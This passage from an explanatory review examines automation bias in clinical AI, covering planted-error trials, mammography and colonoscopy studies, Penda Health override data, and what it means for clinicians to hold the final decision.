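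| Explanation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | She knows what the antibodies mean but writes "ALS" because the tool sounds certain |
| Anchoring | She reads "probable ALS" in a colleague's referral letter and sticks to it after the antibody result arrives |
| Ignorance | She does not know what the antibodies mean and would have written "ALS" without the tool |
| Reasonable deference | She has no antibody result, cannot tell the two diseases apart, and follows a tool that was right in 95 of the last 100 such cases |

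Researchers can't separate these explanations using final answers alone. To rule out ignorance, they need to know how similar clinicians do on the same case without advice. To rule out reasonable deference, they need to check that the case contains enough evidence to refute the advice. Anchoring is harder to rule out, because clinicians can anchor on the tool's suggestion itself.

Researchers can also test whether automation affects clinicians' responses by changing whether the advice is labelled as coming from a person or an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a specialist or an AI had written them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar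 amount under either label. Part of automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice. Wrong advice from either source does the same harm to the patient, but one faulty tool can mislead far more clinicians than one mistaken colleague can.

### Why researchers plant errors

Researchers can test whether clinicians resist wrong advice only in cases where the tool is wrong. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician's initial answer was right and the tool's was wrong in 48 of 736 decisions. That is too few to tell whether physicians in this situation give up a right answer half the time or about a fifth of the time.

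To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, researchers need roughly this many decisions:

decisions needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

For a rate near 65%, as in that study, and a margin of 5 percentage points, the number needed is 3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.0025, or about 350 decisions. Only 6.5% of the dermatology decisions were of the right kind, so collecting 350 would take about 5,400 ordinary decisions, or 335 physicians answering 16 questions each, before allowing for clustering.

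A planted error is a mistake researchers deliberately put in the tool's advice. If they plant errors in half of the cases, and clinicians would get 70% of those cases right on their own, then 35% of all decisions can show whether wrong advice leads clinicians away from a correct answer. Researchers would need about 1,000 decisions, or 63 physicians answering 16 questions each, before allowing for clustering.

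Planting errors also makes the comparison fairer. A tool's own mistakes may fall mostly on hard cases, where clinicians struggle too. When researchers plant the error, they can give some clinicians right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, so the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference between the two groups' results.

### Trained physicians in Pakistan

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues used this design in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They could use conventional resources and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered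 for 22 physicians. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, including the one about myasthenia gravis.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% when the advice was unaltered and 73.3% when it contained planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the most likely diagnosis, averaged over cases, was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

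These results average all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the other three were unaffected, the average loss on the altered cases was 14.0 × 6 ÷ 3, or 28 points. For the most likely diagnosis, the same calculation gives about 37 points. Scores varied more between answers in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if some cases went badly and others did not. But a physician who noticed one error might have distrusted good advice on the next case. If that happened, some of the loss fell on the unaltered cases, and the loss on the three altered cases was smaller than 28 points.

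A tool in routine use should be wrong much less often. If 5% of its suggestions were wrong and each wrong suggestion lowered performance by 28 points, the average loss over all patients would be 0.05 × 28, or 1.4 points. That is small compared with the gains in many simulated-case studies, but the whole loss would fall on one patient in 20. A clinician who sees 40 patients a day would receive about two wrong suggestions daily.

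Whether such a tool still helps depends on how much good advice adds. Let *g* be the average gain from a tool that is always right, compared with no tool, and let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong:

net gain = *g* − 28*e*

If *g* is 7 points, the tool helps on average as long as fewer than a quarter of its suggestions are wrong. Like the earlier formula for net gain, this calculation treats every lost point as equally harmful.

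Qazi and colleagues did not measure *g*, because every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT. The 28-point difference therefore combines two effects, because physicians shown planted errors went without correct advice that might have helped them and also received wrong advice that might have misled them. Suppose physicians would average 72% on the three altered cases without advice, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. Then 13 of the 28 points would come from missing correct advice and 15 from following wrong advice. The trial shows that the quality of the advice affected the physicians' answers, but not how much of the loss was automation bias.

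A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour included an unaided baseline, though it tested an image-reading model rather than a language model. Bihorac reports that 457 US clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and that systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the resulting accuracy as 61.7%. The clinicians did worse than they had with no advice, so a lack of help can't explain the drop.

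The 14-point difference in Pakistan includes physicians who did not consult ChatGPT. About 70% of participants in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the same share consulted it on the altered cases, and the errors had no effect on the other physicians, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points than 28.

The scoring also differs between registrations. In April 2025, before the trial began, the AEA RCT Registry entry *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave two points for the best final diagnosis. A later registration, listed on MedPath as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives 18 points for it and one point for each plausible alternative or correct finding. A wrong final diagnosis loses many more points under the later scoring, so the size of the difference depends partly on this choice. The weighting doesn't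 affect the separate result for the most likely diagnosis.

### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

The older benchmark is an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

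Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the tool's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, so they were not just copying the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the tool was simulated and the readings had no consequences for patients, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

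*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation that used written cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each report had one version with a suitable estimate of cancer risk and another with a misleading one, and the two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey each saw one version of every case, then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

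With misleading estimates, the share of correct recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among ten residents in their first three years. Among ten residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, it barely changed (90.7% to 89.3%). Most worryingly, when the estimate made a cancer look less dangerous, the less experienced residents recommended the right step in 12 of 25 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was suitable.

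Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the misleading estimate, so their count includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone. Some residents certainly lacked knowledge, because even with a suitable estimate, early-stage residents put malignant cases in the right category only 44% of the time. The better evidence of bias is that when residents chose the right category despite a misleading estimate, their recommendation still followed the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They had apparently recognised how suspicious the findings were and then acted as if the tool were right, though some may not have known what to recommend for that category.

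Chanda and colleagues describe automation bias much more narrowly, as a pattern in which people accept nearly all advice, good or bad, and conclude that their dermatologists did not show it. By the broader definition, some of the 17 right answers that those physicians abandoned could be cases of automation bias. Studies that use the term so differently can't be compared by how much "bias" they found. It is safer to compare clinicians' accuracy with right advice, wrong advice and no advice.

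### Experience and training

Experience reduces the effect of wrong advice in most of these studies, but by very different amounts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. Some of the marks wrongly indicated aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel).

| Study | What the percentages measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
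|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct category with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct recommendation with a suitable estimate, then with a misleading one | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Brain-aneurysm study | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

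The most experienced mammogram readers lost 37 points, while advanced residents in the written simulation lost about one. A likely reason is that the simulation's reports described the findings in words, so residents who understood the terms could see that a misleading estimate didn't fit. The mammogram readers had to judge the images themselves, so they had less to check the suggestion against. Also, ten residents, or the 30 readings behind each percentage in the aneurysm study, are too few to show that experienced readers are immune to wrong advice.

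Students appear especially likely to be misled by wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

There is much less evidence about training in AI. In the trial in Pakistan, planted errors still misled physicians after 20 hours of training. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. To find out, researchers would have to randomise both the course and the errors, which would give four groups, and compare how much wrong advice worsened performance with and without training.

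Experience with a disease and training in AI may also help clinicians catch different kinds of errors. A physician who knows that the patient's antibodies point to myasthenia gravis can reject a suggested diagnosis of ALS. A course on language models can teach her to look for invented evidence, such as a muscle test that is not in the record, but she won't learn from it what the antibodies mean.

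### Objections to planted errors

The error rates in these studies are arguably unrealistic. Half of the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistan trial contained errors, as did 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, again altered three of six cases. Researchers use these rates to measure the loss per wrong suggestion, not to estimate how often a real tool is wrong. They can then multiply that loss by a realistic error rate.

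That calculation assumes that the rarity of wrong suggestions doesn't affect how clinicians respond to them, but it probably does. Physicians who have caught two errors in an hour will watch for a third, but they may stop checking after weeks of correct suggestions. High error rates in a study could therefore make clinicians seem more careful than they would be in practice. Dratsch and colleagues partly countered this by starting with ten correct suggestions. A more direct test would give groups of clinicians different error rates and compare their responses to the same planted error.

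The choice of errors matters just as much. If clinicians could not have detected an error from the case, missing it doesn't show how carefully they checked. Almost everyone will catch an absurd error, which makes clinicians look safer than they are. Qazi and colleagues planned subtle errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify. The ALS suggestion seems to meet this standard, since the case included a blood result that was evidence against ALS.

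Before the trial, researchers can give the cases without advice to clinicians similar to those in the trial, to confirm that most know the answer. They can then show another group the advice, tell them that some of it is wrong, and ask them to find the mistakes. The share of mistakes this group finds is a reasonable estimate of the share that careful checking could catch. Clinicians in the trial who catch a smaller share are probably checking less carefully.

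Planted errors may still be of a different kind from real ones. Most of the serious failures in the audit of Penda Health's records were omissions, which a trial that plants only wrong diagnoses would miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study that suggests omissions can do a lot of damage. Ten UK breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, they detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

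Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, which may make them less careful. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. On the other hand, the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each written case and no patients waiting. According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, ordinary time pressure is likely to make errors from automation bias worse.

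Clinicians also miss automated errors in real care. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited AI-drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays less than summaries written by physicians, yet senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts. The trial of a pre-visit chatbot by Tao and colleagues found no evidence of copying in specialists' notes, but it did not test what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong. These studies can't show whether clinicians miss automated errors more or less often in real care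 than in simulations.

Finally, planting errors involves deceiving participants, or at least withholding information from them, because a warning about a particular case would ruin the test. A general warning that the advice may contain mistakes is more honest and resembles the warnings on real tools, but it may make participants more vigilant. The Pakistan trial's public registration stated in advance that one group would receive deliberately flawed information, though the number of altered cases was in a hidden field. Any participant who looked up the trial could therefore have learned what it was testing.

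Clinicians who never learn which advice was wrong may remember a false claim and apply it to a patient. Chanda and colleagues planted no errors, but their invitations did not mention that some of the tool's answers were wrong, and the physicians received no feedback on individual answers. After a planted-error study, researchers should show participants each error, explain the correct answer and let them withdraw their data. If they do this after each session, early participants may warn colleagues who haven't taken part yet. If they wait until the end of an eight-week trial like the one in Pakistan, some clinicians will see patients for weeks before anyone corrects what they read.

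## What it means for the clinician to hold the decision

Developers and researchers usually say that the clinician makes the final decision. They may mean that the clinician has formal authority, which is the legal right and duty to make and sign the decision, or effective authority, which is the practical ability to reach a different decision from the one the model suggests. Effective authority requires information, time, skill and the freedom to disagree.

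In the Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues say that clinical officers could accept, modify or disregard the tool's suggestions and kept full responsibility for their patients. The officers therefore had formal authority over the decision, but whether they could use that authority depended on their workload, their knowledge and their managers.

Liability is separate from holding the decision. It determines who must pay compensation or face discipline when a decision harms a patient. It often falls on whoever signed, even if that person had little chance to decide differently. Someone with more influence, such as a manager who sets how many cases each clinician must clear in an hour, may not be liable.

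Professional autonomy is broader than authority over a decision. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) uses Schulz and Harrison's model of autonomy, which has seven components. The four clinical components are control over which patients to accept, diagnosis and treatment, how others evaluate the care, and other professionals. The other three are choice of specialty and location, control over earnings, and control over the nature and volume of work. A hospital could cut a physician's pay without affecting her authority over a prescription. But if it keeps adding to her workload, she eventually won't have enough time to disagree with the system's advice.

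### Five hard cases

A clinician with formal authority over a decision can have more or less effective authority over it. Suppose the software has already filled in a prescription and she only has to click to accept it. She has effective authority if she has examined the patient and can replace the drug in a few seconds, but less of it if replacing the drug takes twelve clicks and a phone call to the pharmacy.

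A physician with 200 drafts to sign in an hour has 18 seconds for each. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and eight of the drafts are unsafe. He has time to check 30 properly, and if he picks them at random, they will include about one of the unsafe drafts. He signs all 200 and is responsible for all of them, but he has effective authority over only the 30 he can check.

With an ordinary prescription, the patient gets no drug until the clinician acts. If orders instead go ahead unless the clinician vetoes them, the patient gets the drug even when the clinician is busy, asleep or unaware of the order. A veto therefore gives the clinician effective authority only if she learns of the order in time to stop it. Whether a right to veto counts as making the decision is partly a legal question, which also arises when software issues prescriptions without prior review.

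Another clinician has the time, information and skill to disagree, but she must justify every override to her manager and never has to justify agreeing. She will probably let some doubtful advice pass because agreeing is easier. Requiring her to record her reasons either way would favour neither choice, but it would take more of her time.

A clinician who always agrees with the tool because it is always right has the same record as a colleague who signs without reading. They differ in what they would do if the advice were wrong, which ordinary records can't show while the tool makes no mistakes. A clinician can therefore have effective authority without ever overriding the tool, but researchers need a wrong suggestion to detect that authority.

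### The argument that a signature makes a tool safe

Developers and hospitals often rely on an argument like this one:

1. The clinician can spot the tool's errors.
2. She has the time and information to do so.
3. She is free to disagree.
4. She stays skilled enough to keep doing this after months or years with the tool.
5. So if she signs every decision, the tool's errors will not reach patients.

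All four premises have to hold for the same decision. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

An early version of Penda's tool read "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Any officer who had typed the abbreviation would see the mistake, but other errors are harder to catch. Wrong advice has misled even physicians with 20 hours of training in AI.

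Clinicians can't detect some failures from individual cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool that hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A clinician may recognise a false alarm when she examines the patient, but a missed case produces no alert for her to override. She also can't work out a tool's overall error rate from the few patients she sees. The first premise is therefore plausible for errors that contradict facts in front of the clinician, but false for errors that show up only across many patients.

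The second premise depends on how the clinic organises the work. Penda's officers had met the patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, so they were much better placed to check advice than the physician with 200 drafts. The premise also depends on the type of advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a clinician can quickly check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, clinicians who check every diagnosis properly will save little time, and large time savings may be a sign that they are doing little checking. The review presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

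### Freedom to disagree

Grosser and colleagues interviewed seven physicians at two German hospitals who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and all thought that physicians should still make the decisions. But some expected that savings from AI could lead to pressure on physicians to keep costs down, and one imagined that insurers would favour "listening to AI". A few said that disagreeing with the tool would make them doubt their own competence, while others said it would not.

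These expectations come from seven people, interviewed for a median of 21 minutes in a study mainly meant to test the interview questions. The study identifies ways clinicians could lose their freedom to disagree, but doesn't measure how often this happens. The officers at Penda were also positive and felt the tool preserved their autonomy, according to Agweyu and colleagues, who cite interviews by Obong'o and colleagues. Clinicians who feel free to disagree may still rarely do so, so researchers also need to observe their decisions.

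Some of the German physicians argued that they should stay in charge because they are legally accountable. Accountability is a reason to give them effective authority, but it doesn't show that they have it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

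A physician who signs 200 drafts an hour catches few errors, though his signature may reassure the hospital and give lawyers someone to name. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The review cites an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's public health service, has begun to receive claims in which AI use may have played a part. It's too early to say whether courts will blame clinicians, hospitals or developers.

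Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a tool's advice, and that they give a reason other than that the tool advised it. This could protect a clinician who had time to think, but one with 18 seconds per draft would probably paste in a standard sentence.

### Whether clinicians stay skilled

The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

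The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, they missed adenomas in about 39 patients in whom they would previously have found one.

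The study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases, so the patients may have differed in other ways. Advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, were found at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), though they were too rare to rule out a change.

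Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* quotes the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest instead that endoscopists may have reallocated their skill. If AI reliably finds growths, endoscopists may spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

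The study did not measure where endoscopists directed their attention, so it can't test this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, the patients examined without AI may still have been worse off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, which suggests they were waiting for its marks. The two worry that trainees may never learn to search properly.

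Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle the matter. They added that a trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI if clinicians in the comparison arm have become worse at working without it. This could apply to the Penda trial, because some officers in the control arm had probably used the tool until days before the trial began. Any skill they had lost would inflate the tool's measured benefit, while anything they had learned from it would have the opposite effect.

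A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
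|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced group and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced group. Looking at the 13 endoscopists individually, the researchers counted six who got worse, five who improved and two who stayed the same.

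Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish endoscopists were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks may fade once they are gone. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss of skill because it did not count small polyps. The less experienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some decline. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

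The fourth premise therefore remains uncertain. The Polish study is a reason to check for loss of skill, especially where clinicians use a tool only on some days. Neither study involved language models, and clinicians may lose the ability to work out a diagnosis at a different rate from the ability to spot a growth on a screen.

### When overriding is the mistake

The sign-off argument concerns only bad advice. Clinicians can also harm patients by rejecting good advice, so a high override rate does not show that they are using their authority well.

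In the Penda trial, a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs with red alerts, which warn of a critical concern. The panel rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate (494 definitely and 424 mostly), was neutral about 40, and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%). The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' choices unjustified.

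A diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues gives the counts behind these totals:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they showed some ability to tell the two apart. But they fully followed about a fifth of each. They adopted at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of 42 cases (60%), close to the 58% for harmful advice in the earlier Penda study. The percentages for unsafe advice are rough because there were only 42 unsafe outputs.

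The figure of 71.6% needs careful reading. The panel judged that officers were justified in 92% of the cases where they followed the advice fully, 15% of those where they followed it partly and 8% of those where they did not follow it. In more than two thirds of the unjustified choices (487 of 716), the officer had partly followed the advice. The "partly followed" category would include an officer who accepted only the most important of four suggestions as well as one who accepted only the least important.

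The panel's ratings of the officers' decisions may also have largely repeated its ratings of the advice. Officers fully followed safe advice 180 times and neutral or unsafe advice 15 times. Of the decisions to follow advice fully, the panel judged 180 justified and 15 unjustified. The published data do not link the two ratings case by case, so the matching counts could be a coincidence. But the counts would also match if the panel approved of following advice whenever it considered the advice safe.

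An officer may also have had a good reason that the panel could not see because the officer did not write it down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to afford it. But unrecorded reasons would have to be very common to explain most of the 716 choices. The panel judged only 18 of the 232 complete rejections to be justified, so it considered at least 188 of the 206 rejections of safe advice unjustified.

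The red-alert figures cover one version of one tool, and only the cases it flagged as most serious. They don't cover officers' responses to milder warnings, and they can't show whether officers who "followed" advice would have done the same without it. But they are good evidence that officers often kept plans that experienced local physicians considered worse than the tool's advice.

### What happened after the unsafe advice

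Agweyu and colleagues do not report what happened to the patients for whom the tool gave the 42 unsafe outputs. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, so the 25 unsafe outputs that officers at least partly followed probably did not cause any death or admission that the researchers knew about. They could still have caused milder harm, such as side effects from an unnecessary drug.

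The earlier study followed up 115 harmful outputs, 67 of which appeared at least partly in the officer's final note. Reviewers found no patient who had come to harm as a result. In one case, an officer followed harmful advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. In another, an officer overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. Most patients in primary care recover even after a poor decision, so a lack of detected harm doesn't mean the advice was sound.

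In 362 of the 1,469 encounters in that study, the officer kept a potentially harmful plan although the tool had given helpful guidance, more than five times the 67 encounters in which harmful advice reached the final note. These are again reviewers' judgements of risk, and most of the plans probably caused no injury.

### Measuring who holds the decision

Researchers can easily count overrides, but the total doesn't show whether clinicians rejected the recommendations that were wrong. If two clinicians each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 100, one could have rejected all 50 wrong recommendations and the other none of them.

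| | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides of right advice | 60 | 95 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 40% | 5% |
| Share of wrong advice overridden | 80% | 10% |

Both have an override rate of 10%, but the first catches most of the tool's errors, while the second does no better than overriding 100 recommendations at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes override rates as a safety indicator but says they still need validation. This example suggests that researchers should at least report justified and unjustified overrides separately.

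Someone then has to decide which overrides were justified. An override is justified if the clinician had good reason for it at the time, even if the patient later did badly. Experts disagree about which overrides meet this standard. In the earlier Penda study, one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 safety concerns classed as major. Experts may also favour or distrust a plan if they know it came from the tool. Researchers can reduce these problems by showing the experts the case with both plans unlabelled, and by asking the clinician for her reasons soon after the decision.

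Researchers could also look at how clinicians edit a draft before signing it. Changes to the diagnosis, drug, dose, tests or follow-up are more informative than a count of changed words, which is misleading because a clinician may rewrite every sentence and leave a dangerous dose unchanged. Making few edits doesn't prove that a clinician was careless, though, and a heavily edited draft may contain mistakes the clinician added.

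Software can also record how long a clinician takes to sign. A very short time can show that she did not review the draft, since nobody can read two pages in four seconds. A long time doesn't prove that she reviewed it, because she may have answered the phone with the draft open. If managers set a minimum time, some clinicians will wait before clicking. An expert who has just examined the patient may need only a few seconds, so researchers should compare signing times only when the drafts are similar and the clinicians know their patients about equally well.

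Planting errors in the model's advice is the most direct test of whether a clinician would notice bad advice, and it works even for a clinician who has never needed to override the model. But a clinician who catches every planted error in a quiet room may miss the same errors with 200 drafts waiting. She may also catch an error at work and still sign the draft because she fears her manager. To measure effective authority, researchers have to run the test under the workload and rules of the real job. If a clinician signs a draft but reports the error in a confidential questionnaire afterward, she probably lacks the freedom to reject the draft rather than the skill to spot the error.

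None of these measures shows whether clinicians could still manage without the tool. Finding out requires a separate test of their unassisted work, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, ideally with a baseline from before they started using the tool.

### The case against a final human say

If a tool is right more often than clinicians at some task, and clinicians can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong, their overrides will on average make decisions worse. Patients presumably care more about getting the right treatment than about who chose it, so always giving clinicians the final decision in such a case would protect their authority but harm their patients.

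The Penda figures lend this argument some support. For red alerts, officers rejected 206 safe outputs and 17 unsafe ones, a ratio of about 12 to 1. If rejecting a safe output did about as much harm as rejecting an unsafe one prevented, the freedom to reject did patients more harm than good. In the quality-improvement study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, which also suggests that its advice was usually worth taking. On written cases, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who used it.

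For some narrow tasks, clinicians already no longer do all the checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for eye disease and no specialist reviewed its result. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The review also covers MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial supports reducing human checking but not removing it.

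Several arguments favor leaving the decision with the clinician. "Safe" advice is not always better than what the clinician had planned, so some of the 206 rejections may have done patients no harm. The tool at Penda also worked from notes that an officer had written after examining the patient, so its results don't show how it would perform without an officer. Hospitals may trust a tool for years before anyone checks whether it is reliable, as with the Epic Sepsis Model. In the dispute over colonoscopy, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that one side asks who cares, if AI finds more cancer, and the other answers that an unsupervised system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

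Some decisions have no single right answer. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments because one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to avoid months in hospital. A tool's accuracy on test cases does not justify overruling either patient, and someone has to find out what each of them wants.

These replies weaken the argument less for narrow, well-tested tasks than for general medical care. If outside evaluations keep finding that a tool outperforms clinicians at a task, and most of their overrides on that task are unjustified, a hospital has good reason to restrict overriding. It could ask a second clinician to settle each disagreement, which would preserve human authority while limiting the harm from one clinician's mistake. To find out whether that helps, researchers would need to randomise patients between a clinician's final say, a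 second opinion on disagreements, and the tool's decision alone. None of the trials described here did so, and letting the tool decide alone would be ethical only for tasks where earlier studies had shown it to be safe.

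## How the tool and the order of work shape who decides

How much a clinician actually decides depends partly on choices that developers and clinics make before she meets the patient, such as whether she sees the tool's advice before forming her own view and whether the order form is already filled in. Researchers have tested some of these choices in randomised experiments, mostly with written cases or images, but others still rest on judgement.

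### Who gives the first opinion

Clinicians who assess a case before consulting the tool form a view that it has not influenced. If they consult it first, it may suggest a diagnosis before they have reached their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, using the cases and rubric from the 2024 GPT-4 diagnostic trial.

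In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians answered using their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the software, and then kept or revised those answers. The software also produced a table showing whether the physician, the model or both had proposed each possible diagnosis, with a short critique. The table was optional in the AI-first arm. It was meant to appear automatically in the AI-second arm, but the software left it out in 10% of cases there. Physicians could then question the software before submitting a final answer.

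| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers in the AI-second arm | 75% |
| Final answers, AI second | 82% |
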